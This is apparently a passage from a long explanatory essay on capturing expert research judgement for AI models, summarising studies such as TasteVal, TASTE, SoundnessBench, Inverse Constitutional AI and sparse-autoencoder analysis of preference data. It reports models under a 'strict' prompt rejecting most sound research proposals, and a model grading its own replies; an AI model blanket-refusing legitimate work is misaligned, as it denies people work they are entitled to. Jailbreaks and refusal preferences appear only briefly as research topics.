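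In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. They set eight machine-learning problems, had at least two of 24 experts attempt each, and gave every attempt 40 hours on one processor. A separate AI agent wrote the code for both experts and models so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), where twice as efficiently means reaching the same score in half the time. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

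The experts did have one habit worth teaching to the models. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human competitors first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The habit is easy to state, and a developer can check whether teaching it improves results.

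### When there is nothing to measure

Both studies gave the models a number to improve. The senior researcher had no such number when judging the lie-detector proposal, and developers most need expert judgement in cases like this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problems to work on.

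Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures also don't show that people would have done better without seeing them. But the drops do suggest that some of the models' advantage comes from having a clear target.

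*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examines a choice that comes before any target exists. Trehan and Chopra showed eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and asked whether the project should next take the direction its authors had suggested or one from a similar paper. Depending on the model, 45.0% to 67.5% of choices matched the authors' suggestion whichever option came first, and 15.0% to 36.2% consistently went the other way. In a pilot with ten people, 61% of choices matched the authors'. Trehan and Chopra treat disagreement with the authors as a difference in preference, not a mistake, because nobody knows which direction would have led to better research.

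The expert intuitions that are hardest to replace often have the least evidence behind them. If nobody can measure whether a research direction was good, there is no target, which is a good reason to want expert judgement. But the experts have had no clear feedback on their choices either, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition fails, which weakens the case for trusting that judgement.

One way forward is to divide a verdict into parts and look for feedback on each. Tests by von Klinski and colleagues support the objection that the instruction gives away the label. Researchers also learn fairly quickly what studies cost. They get much less feedback on the objection that a result would change no decision, since a result can influence decisions years later without anyone tracing them back to it. A developer could teach a model to treat a given-away label as a reason for rejection, and to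 ask whoever proposes a study whether its result would change any decision.

### Error, noise, preference and disagreement

When two researchers reach opposite verdicts on the same proposal, the developer needs to know why before using either verdict for training. One of them may have made an error, such as overlooking the control in the revised lie-detector study. In that case, the agent should point out what the researcher missed, ask for a new verdict and discard the old one. A majority vote won't correct an error that most experts share, so the agent should check verdicts against outcomes where those exist.

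*Noise* is variation that the expert would not defend, such as judging a proposal more harshly because it came last in the pile. Resubmitting some proposals unchanged shows how much noise there is. Averaging several verdicts reduces it, and a model can also reduce it by learning the expert's usual pattern. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. Statistical models of the clinicians' judgements were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians were, because the models weighed the same evidence the same way every time.

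Correcting an average for noise is easier than correcting individual labels. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* divides the 34% merge rate for AI-written patches by the 68% rate for human-written ones, which gives 50%. This makes the comparison between people and models fairer, but it doesn't identify which rejections were noise, so it can't be used to remove noisy labels from a set of preference pairs.

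The chemists with opposite tastes in ring structures are probably showing personal preference. Each would give the same verdict again, and neither is obviously mistaken. Averaging their verdicts would produce a model that rates ring structures neutrally, which neither chemist does. A developer should record which chemist holds each preference and apply it only when the model works for that chemist. A software project's house style should likewise apply only to work on that project.

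In a legitimate disagreement, unlike a difference in preference, each side thinks the other should change its mind, and the evidence doesn't yet settle who is right. In one TASTE discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. The researcher saw it as a simple first step, but their partner thought it lacked novelty. Both kept their rankings after hearing each other out.

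When such a disagreement is about facts, the agent can turn it into a prediction and test it, as Luikham did with instructed and uninstructed lies. No experiment will settle a disagreement about how to weigh novelty against usefulness, so the developer should keep both verdicts with their reasons and let the people responsible for the research decide the balance. If the developer records only "rejected", the model will learn one side's priorities as if they were facts about good research.

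## Inferring reasons from many past choices

A language model can also look for an expert's reasons without asking the expert, by reading hundreds of past decisions in one prompt and proposing what they have in common. This takes none of the expert's time and doesn't rely on self-reports, which can be sincere but wrong. However, the reasons the model proposes are also only hypotheses.

### Learning from tutors' replies

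Cho and colleagues tried this with maths tutoring. Their data came from real conversations between tutors and primary-school children, each ending with a mistake by the child. The data included two replies to each mistake, the one a novice tutor sent and the one an expert teacher would have sent instead. The researchers gave 320 of these conversations, as many as would fit in the prompt, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the decisions an expert makes before replying.

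A typical result had eight steps. The tutor should identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check that the child understands, and finish with praise.

For comparison, Cho and colleagues used guidance based on interviews with four expert tutors. Wang and colleagues, who had collected the conversations, had conducted these interviews and condensed the answers into three steps, each with a menu of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write two other versions of the guidance, one without seeing any conversations and one based on the conversations but with exactly three steps.

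In the first of two experiments, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. It also graded the replies from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths saw sample replies, and most also saw one kind of guidance. Each person then replied to five mistakes. The table shows how much the guidance raised GPT-4o's average score, and how far the novices fell short of the experts on usefulness and caring.

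| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| From GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| From the conversations, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| From the conversations, in any number of steps | 0.716 | −0.088 |

Guidance from the conversations beat guidance from the interviews by 0.246 points in the first experiment. In the second, it narrowed the gap between novices and experts by a further 0.517 points, leaving them roughly level. Requiring three steps made results worse by 0.093 points in the first experiment and 0.552 in the second. The three-step version had no step about encouragement, which may explain much of the decline.

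The replies improved mostly in how kind they sounded. Compared with the interview guidance, guidance from the conversations raised the novices' caring scores by 0.818 points, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. With guidance from the conversations, about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job".

Cho and colleagues take the results as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. But the interviewed experts had included encouragement. The menus listed both "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" among about twenty other options. So the experts may have told the interviewers what mattered, and the three-step framework then made it easy to miss. If so, the problem was how their knowledge was written down, which is easier to fix than experts being unable to express it.

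The model may not have needed expert behaviour to learn about kindness. GPT-4o's replies scored about the same overall with a college's general tips on correcting students as with guidance from the conversations. On usefulness, however, guidance from the conversations beat two such tip sheets by 0.404 and 0.603 points, which is better evidence that the model had extracted something specific to teaching maths.

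### A model as author and grader

In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies and graded them, so it could have been rewarding its own style. The experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without guidance, and 0.675 points lower than its replies with guidance from the conversations. The experts' narrow lead over the unguided model suggests that the scale may be measuring something other than expertise.

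Cho and colleagues checked the grader, GPT-4o, against eight people with tutoring experience, who rated replies from 40 conversations without knowing where the replies came from. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and theirs was 0.707 overall, where 1 means the same order. GPT-4o agreed with them more closely on how caring a reply was (0.787) than on whether it would help a child learn (0.541). The study did not test the replies with children.

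The main findings held when Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, graded the same replies, and when two Claude 4.5 models repeated the first experiment from start to finish. With the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, however, the interview guidance did better than any guidance the model inferred. Guidance from one to three conversations gave unstable results, and beyond a certain number, adding more conversations didn't help.

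A senior researcher's rejections are harder to learn from than these replies because "this won't work" gives only the verdict, while a tutor's reply demonstrates the skill. GPT-4o could also compare an expert reply with a novice reply to the same mistake. The closest equivalent for research proposals is a preference pair of two proposals.

### From preference pairs to principles

*Constitutional AI*, a training method from 2022, uses a written list of principles to judge a model's answers. A *principle* here is a general sentence in plain language, such as "choose the more polite response". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They started with people's choices and searched for a short list of principles from which a language model could reproduce them. Their method, ICAI, has five steps:

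1. A language model reads one preference pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice. If the lie-detector proposal lost to a study of plain factual statements, the model might suggest "prefer the proposal whose instructions don't reveal the labels", "prefer the cheaper proposal" and "prefer the proposal without a probe".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
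3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. The principle can favour the first option, favour the second, or be irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that rarely apply, then keeps those with the most correct votes minus incorrect ones.

An LLM judge then uses the finished list to predict the choices, preferably on pairs that weren't used to write it. When Findeis and colleagues removed the voting and selection in steps 4 and 5, performance fell on every dataset they tried. This suggests that a model's first explanation of a choice is of little use until it has been checked against other choices.

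*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures of success. A principle's *coverage* is the share of pairs to which it applies. Its *accuracy* is the share of those pairs on which it favours the option the person chose. *Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of all choices that the whole list of principles and the method of combining their votes together reproduce.

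Suppose the researcher has made five choices between proposals, and a model has voted on them using the three principles above. "Right" means a vote or prediction matches the researcher's choice, and a dash means the principle doesn't apply.

| Pair | Instructions don't reveal the labels | Cheaper | No probe | Majority vote | Most accurate principle decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
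| 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | – | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | – | Right | – | Right | Right |
| 5 | – | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong |

The principle about instructions has 40% coverage and 100% accuracy. "Cheaper" applies to every pair but is right on only three, giving it 100% coverage and 60% accuracy. "No probe" has 60% coverage and 67% accuracy. A majority vote reproduces three of the five choices, for a reconstruction accuracy of 60%. With the same principles and votes, letting the most accurate applicable principle decide reproduces four, or 80%.

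A principle's perfect accuracy on two pairs is weak evidence that it will hold on new ones. In one run of ICAI by Clifford and colleagues, the selected principles averaged 88.0% accuracy on the pairs used to find them, but only 59.4% on new pairs. The median principle applied to just 0.4% of the original pairs, or about two in every 500.

### What the principles recover

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on choices made by rules they had written themselves, so they knew the true reasons. One set of 30 pairs followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The lists ICAI produced often came close to the original rules. This is the most direct evidence that it can find the actual reasons behind choices, but anyone could see these reasons in the text, while a flaw in an experiment's design is much harder to see.

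Findeis and colleagues then tested AlpacaEval, a public collection of people's choices between models' answers. A list of principles didn't help GPT-4o here, because its choices already matched most of the people's. High reconstruction accuracy on such data may therefore come from the judge's existing tendencies rather than the principles. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the chosen one. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices without principles, but 66% with principles derived from 65 reversed pairs. A developer working with a researcher's verdicts should likewise run the judge with and without the list, because only the difference in accuracy is evidence for the principles.

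The method can also describe one person's taste. Findeis and colleagues wrote separate lists for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Each list improved predictions of its own user's choices but did not transfer well to the other's. But the users had made only 9 and 12 choices, too few to set any aside for testing.

With only 12 choices, some principles will fit by luck. Suppose a model proposes 400 principles that are unrelated to how the expert chose, so that each principle favours the expert's option in any given choice with a probability of one half. About eight of them would still match at least 10 of the 12 choices. With 60 choices, it is very unlikely that any of the 400 would match at least 50, although the proportion is the same.

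To get more data from the researcher's verdicts, an agent could pair every accepted proposal with every rejected one. With 10 accepted and 30 rejected, this would give 300 pairs. But each accepted proposal would appear in 30 of them, so an accidental feature of one proposal could look like a principle with 30 supporting cases. To test its list of inferred principles fairly, the agent should set aside whole proposals, along with every pair that contains them.

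### Why a list is not a decision rule

Suppose the researcher has to choose between a cheap study whose instructions reveal the labels and an expensive one whose instructions don't. The invented list contains a principle in favour of each but doesn't rank them, so whoever applies the list has to decide which matters more. The ripple-down rules settled such conflicts by their order, with rule 4 overriding rule 2 whenever both applied.

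Clifford and colleagues measured how much predictions depend on the way principles are applied, using six language models and three datasets of people's choices. For each combination of model and dataset, they selected 30 principles and compared several ways of turning them into predictions. An LLM judge reading the list and a majority vote of the principles picked the same response in 73.4% of new pairs. Two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would agree about 53% of the time, so the principles do constrain the outcome, but in more than a quarter of pairs it depended on which of the two methods was used.

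A refined method called ICAI+ tries each candidate principle on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. For middling principles, it shows the model examples where the principle succeeded and failed, and prompts it to write a better version. The original principles could be narrow, such as a preference for "more specific hashtags". The refined ones tend to be broader and often have exceptions. For example, one is to follow numerical limits precisely unless doing so makes the answer inaccurate.

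| How the principles become a prediction | Accuracy with original principles | Accuracy with refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Refinement raised the LLM judge's reconstruction accuracy by only one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The majority vote improved by almost four points, and its agreement with the judge rose to 78.4%. Clifford and colleagues convincingly explain that when principles are vague, a judge can use its own preferences to fill the gaps, while a vote count can't. Some of the judge's original lead therefore came from its own preferences rather than the list of principles. After refinement, more of the reasoning is in the list, where the researcher can read and correct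 it.

A decision tree can record which principle wins when by checking one principle at a time, but it reproduces a majority vote very inefficiently. With 29 principles, every path ending in "yes" has to include at least 15 yes votes, and Clifford and colleagues prove that an exact tree needs at least 2^14, or 16,384, endpoints. Smaller trees use a few principles and leave out the rest. They could suit a researcher who rejects a proposal for a single fatal flaw better than people who weigh many small virtues.

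Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which one it favoured 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. One model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement between models is inconsistency that a single model also shows. Much of the rest comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, while DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes on the original principles. Today's stronger models may differ less, but a developer who writes principles with one model and applies them with another should still check that both interpret them the same way.

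### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

ICAI begins by asking a language model to explain choices, so it can miss any reason the model doesn't generate. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with the differences between the two responses in each pair and uses the choices only at the end.

Their method first converts each response into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. The result encodes how the responses differ, but not in a form people can read. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a fixed set of 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Another model marks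 300 further pairs using only that description. Movva and colleagues drop the feature if these marks don't match its activity.

The last step is to estimate how much each feature affects the choice between responses A and B:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here *z* is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the choices. Including length prevents a feature from getting credit just because long responses tend to have it. If β is large and positive, people tend to choose responses with the feature.

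Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on the same scale used earlier for probes, where 0.5 is chance. About four readable features per pair therefore gave roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, and a developer can't use this method to inspect what accounts for the rest.

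One dataset included people's written reasons, which the method never used. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference is encouraging, but it can't confirm that the features caused the choices, because the written reasons may be wrong too. Many of Wu's participants, for example, gave reasons for choices they had never made.

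Studying the responses separately from the choices can also show which preferences the choices can't reveal, because choices reveal a preference only about things that differ within a pair. If every proposal the researcher compared used instructed lies, the verdicts can't show whether the researcher objects to instructed lies. An agent can check for such gaps before asking for any verdicts and add pairs to fill them.

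The method also found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI. Finding a preference can be just as valuable when developers don't want to teach it. For example, the method found that Chatbot Arena users vote heavily against responses that refuse a request, even a harmful one, which ICAI missed. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. This raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, without hurting performance on other tests.

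Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. The score becomes a weighted sum of features, so a developer can trace it to particular features and change their weights. In the lie-detector case, if a feature responded to the word "probe", the developer could set its weight to zero without retraining the whole model. The developer would need a correct description of the feature, and Zhang and colleagues rely on GPT-4o for the descriptions.

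For research proposals, the embeddings are probably the weak point. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The flaw in the lie-detector proposal is also a matter of correctness. Changing one sentence about who receives which instruction can fix it, but would barely change the embedding. A language model given both versions would be more likely to detect the difference. ICAI can also work with a few dozen pairs, whereas these feedback datasets are much larger than any one researcher's record of decisions.

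### Principles that predict without explaining

Different principles can fit the same choices equally well. Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI with two models on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries compare models' answers, often on controversial topics. DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships. GPT-4o-mini's principles were more about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice. The two lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices. Both might be partly right, but their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

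A principle can also predict choices well by naming a surface cue rather than the real reason. In one dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability reduced a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were apparently rejecting irrelevant advice. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model that learned "avoid sustainability" would predict their choices well but fail a user who asked about recycling.

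Length is a harder case. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and it matched annotators' choices on about 57% of the pairs it covered in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also reports that people favoured more verbose responses in all three datasets it compares. People may prefer longer responses because they contain useful detail, or they may simply be impressed by length. If they are impressed by length, the principle describes the annotators accurately but is still a bad one to teach.

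Other traces of the decision might help to tell these apart. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes recording how people read the responses as well as which one they choose. In one of its examples, the reader's attention settled on an odd remark about using mayonnaise as a weapon, which was in the response they chose. The gaze data narrows down what the reader noticed, but it can't show whether the remark counted for or against that response.

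Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether annotators used the principles their method finds. Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it caused anyone's choice. So if a developer uses an inferred list as a reward rubric, the model will learn the surface cues along with the real reasons.

Testing the list on new pairs from the same source won't expose such a cue. Suppose every probing study the researcher has rejected had instructions that revealed the labels, and every study they have accepted had no probe and no such flaw. "Reject studies that use a probe" then has the same coverage and accuracy as the real reason, and this will stay true as long as new proposals follow the same pattern. The researcher's record can't separate the two reasons, because it contains no study to which only one of them applies.

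## Putting the judgement into prompts

Suppose contrast cases have shown, as the record alone could not, that the senior researcher rejects studies in which the instruction gives away the label, whether or not they use a probe. The quickest way to give a model this reason is to write it into the prompt. The form the reason takes in the prompt affects which later proposals the model gets wrong.

### Five ways to write down one reason

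| Form | What goes into the prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare rule | "Never use instructed lying." |
| Rule with its rationale and scope | "If a study trains a detector on answers given under instructions, check whether the instruction alone predicts the label. If it does, the detector may learn the instruction, and its score says little about lying. Studies that measure the effect of instructions are exempt." |
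| Rubric | 3 points if the instruction does not predict the label, 2 if the result would change a decision, 1 if the study fits the budget |
| Past verdicts | The original proposal with the verdict "rejected", and the version with the control with the verdict "accepted" |
| Stored memory | A dated note of the rejection and its reason, which a search adds to the prompt when a new proposal resembles the old one |

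The bare rule also blocks the repaired proposal, because the lies are still instructed even though the control changes the instructions. And it allows a study of flattery in which every flattering answer follows an instruction to flatter. That study has the original flaw but involves no lying. A narrower rule, "never let the instruction predict the label", handles both cases correctly. But it would still block the study of how much instructions distort a probe's scores, which is the case that needed an exception in the ripple-down rules.

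Adding the rationale and scope to an instruction helps with cases nobody listed. A model that knows why the instruction matters can recognise the same fault in the flattery study. But it can also apply the rationale too broadly. Almost every dataset has some feature that correlates with the label, so a model looking for such features could find a reason to reject almost any dataset. The stated scope includes only the exceptions the researcher has met so far.

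The rubric can give a fatally flawed study the same score as one that is only weak. A cheap, relevant study whose instructions give away the label scores 3 out of 6, and so does an expensive study that has clean data but would change no decision. The researcher would probably call the first worthless and the second merely poor. If a fault is enough to reject a proposal, the rubric should require the proposal to be free of it before any points count.

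The two past verdicts in the table differ in one respect, so "this researcher dislikes probes" can't explain them. An ordinary sample of verdicts would rarely include such a clean comparison. Even this pair is consistent with more than one lesson. Only the accepted version mentions a control, so a model might start approving anything that includes one.

Storing the note in memory keeps the prompt short, but its usefulness then depends on the search that retrieves it. The flattery study shares little vocabulary with the lie-detector proposal, so a similarity search may fail to retrieve the note in the one case where it is needed. A sound probing study uses all the same words as the proposal, so the search will probably retrieve the note, and the model then has to work out that it doesn't apply.

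### What a rubric and examples added on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tried several of these forms on the verdicts in TASTE. They asked models to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher, and compared prompts that included the rubric the researchers had used, examples of past verdicts, both, or neither.

The rubric ran to several pages. It described the fellowship the proposals were meant for (four months, two fellows, $15,000 a month each for computing) and tied each score to a standard, from typical model output at 1 to a full-time researcher's idea at 5. It also listed complaints that should not lower a score, such as the choice of one dataset over another, because the fellows could fix that later. A proposal should be marked down, though, if it added nothing to a widely circulated paper.

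They split the benchmark's 45 questions three times, each time into 30 for examples and 15 for testing. Each model therefore received 90 proposals, with the researchers' scores, rankings and comments from before and after discussion. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the estimate for experienced researchers is 77%.

| Model | No help | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
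| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric helped 15 of the 19 models, usually by a few points. Adding examples to the rubric helped 12 and hurt 6. Opus 5 scored 35% with examples, which is much worse than it did with no help and far enough below chance that bad luck is unlikely to explain it. It seems to have learned something from the examples that was wrong for the new proposals.

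The models' written justifications suggest that, with examples in the prompt, they often built a crude profile of the researcher and predicted from that. In one justification, the model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marks down ideas that rely on synthetic data and saves high scores for concrete security measurements. It then checked the two proposals for those features. This is a more detailed version of the lesson "this researcher dislikes probes". Such a profile can still raise a model's score, because one researcher supplied so many of the labels. Baig and colleagues used the rubric alone for their main results, even though the average was slightly higher with examples. That seems right for a benchmark of judgement.

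With the rubric, Fable 5 came first at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Capability in other work made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, scored 56%, ahead of Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. Baig and colleagues give a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way for each model, so most of this ranking could be noise. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time.

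Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It was also right on 64% of the pairs where other researchers mostly agreed with the label and 56% of the pairs where they mostly disagreed, though there were only 16 pairs in the second group.

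The prompts also asked the model to predict someone else's verdict, which may not be the best way to get good judgement from it. When Baig and colleagues kept the rubric but asked for the model's own opinion, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%, and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. A developer who wants an agent to apply the senior researcher's standards should try both wordings.

The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion with a partner, while the models had no partner. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post by Baig and colleagues doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

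### Telling a model to ignore something

Each proposal in TASTE answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. According to the rubric, all the proposals answered their questions well enough, so the researchers should judge only the ideas. The models' prompts included this instruction, but the models often didn't follow it.

The effect was largest when both proposals answered the same question. In those pairs, 42% of the models' justifications rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was also less accurate on these pairs, getting 31% right compared with 69% when the questions differed. Other researchers agreed with 82% of the labels on the shared-question pairs.

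Baig and colleagues then deleted the question from the prompt. On pairs that shared a question, this raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, bringing Fable 5 to 47% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 50%. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 18 such pairs, and the models still did only about as well as guessing. On the other pairs, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 69% to 61%, though the five models' average didn't change.

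Removing a distracting detail can work better than telling the model to ignore it. If the senior researcher's verdicts shouldn't depend on which laboratory a proposal came from, the agent should remove the laboratory's name before the model reads the proposal. This isn't possible when the detail matters for another reason. For example, the agent can't hide that a study uses a probe, because the model needs to know that to judge the design.

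Models may also detect a quality but give it the wrong weight. Baig and colleagues asked the models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' answers about novelty tracked the researchers' preferences well but had no correlation with the models' own preferences. Those followed the models' answers about importance very closely, which predicted the researchers' preferences less well. Telling models to give novelty more weight might therefore help more than explaining what novelty is, but the study didn't test such an instruction.

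### Newer models on the same test

More capable models have not done better on TASTE. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Zvi reports in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #195* that scores decline over time once a shortcut is removed, most steeply for OpenAI's models.

The August data already contained one possible shortcut. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that rated those four correctly could get 40 of the 92 pairs right. On the other 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62%, but GPT-5.6 Terra scored 35% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29%.

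A model that knew nothing about research would score about 50%, so a score of 29% means that the model had fairly consistent preferences opposite to the researchers'. Such results may reflect a difference in research philosophy, as Zvi suggests, since the labels are opinions. Either way, a developer who wants a model to reproduce the researchers' judgement needs a prompt that overcomes the model's existing preferences.

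Models that score low on TASTE may still have research judgement that shows on other tasks. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, where models designed studies and saw the results, the leading models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Those models could correct a bad idea after one failed experiment. On TASTE, models have to predict what a group of people thought about research that nobody has done.

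### Asking for a stricter judgement

The lie-detector proposal had a fault in its method, and TASTE mixes such faults with questions of importance and novelty. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judgement of method alone. They started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers agreed closely about how sound the work was, dropping any with a middling score. A language model extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each remaining paper and left out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 flawed according to the reviewers.

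They gave the proposals to 12 models with two prompts. In the standard prompt, they asked for a structured assessment. In the strict prompt, they told the model to assume a proposal was flawed unless the idea and the design were clearly strong.

| Model | Flawed proposals rejected: standard | Flawed proposals rejected: strict | Sound proposals approved: standard | Sound proposals approved: strict |
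|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 100.0% | 74.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 72.2% | 97.2% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7% | 76.4% | 98.1% | 60.4% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 80.1% | 91.8% | 36.2% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the flawed proposals. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models also rejected most of the sound proposals. The average of their accuracy on flawed proposals and their accuracy on sound ones was 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. On average, the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling good designs from bad.

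Individual models differed widely from the average. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 69.3%, so it could probably already detect some of the faults but had been too lenient under the standard prompt. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 models under the standard prompt but rejected everything under the strict one. A prompt tuned on one of these models would therefore produce very different reviews on the other.

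The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had read the full papers and may have marked a study down for weak results that its plan did not reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged flawed. The models are also less capable than today's best, but TASTE gives reason not to assume that newer ones are better at this.

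A developer who sees that the senior researcher rejects 30 proposals out of 40 might tell the model to "be strict". That prompt would reproduce the rejection rate but not the judgement, because it gives no reason for rejecting a proposal. Telling the model to check whether the instruction predicts the label gives it something to look for. Comparing general strictness with specific reasons would be a useful experiment, but Ho and colleagues did not do it.

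### Instructions written from feedback

In several methods, a language model rather than a person writes the prompt, based on an expert's reactions. An early one, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), used edits. A model wrote summaries and emails, and a user simulated by GPT-4 corrected the drafts. After each correction, a language model described the preference that would explain it and stored the description with the task. For a new task, the system looked up the most similar past tasks, combined their descriptions and added the result to the prompt. This reduced how much the user had to edit, without training the model.

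An edit gives more information than a rejection. If the senior researcher had rewritten the proposal so that both kinds of answer followed the same instruction, the agent would have had two versions to compare without any extra work. But experts usually edit only work that is worth saving, and a researcher who thinks the result wouldn't change any decision has nothing to correct in the draft.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves prompts using written feedback on a model's attempts. The system runs the current prompt on a few tasks, then gives a language model the record of each attempt along with comments on what went wrong. The language model proposes a new prompt, which the system keeps if it does better on those tasks. The system maintains a pool of prompts that each do best on at least one task, which preserves useful instructions that haven't yet improved overall results.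 Agrawal and colleagues report better results on average than a standard form of reinforcement learning, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

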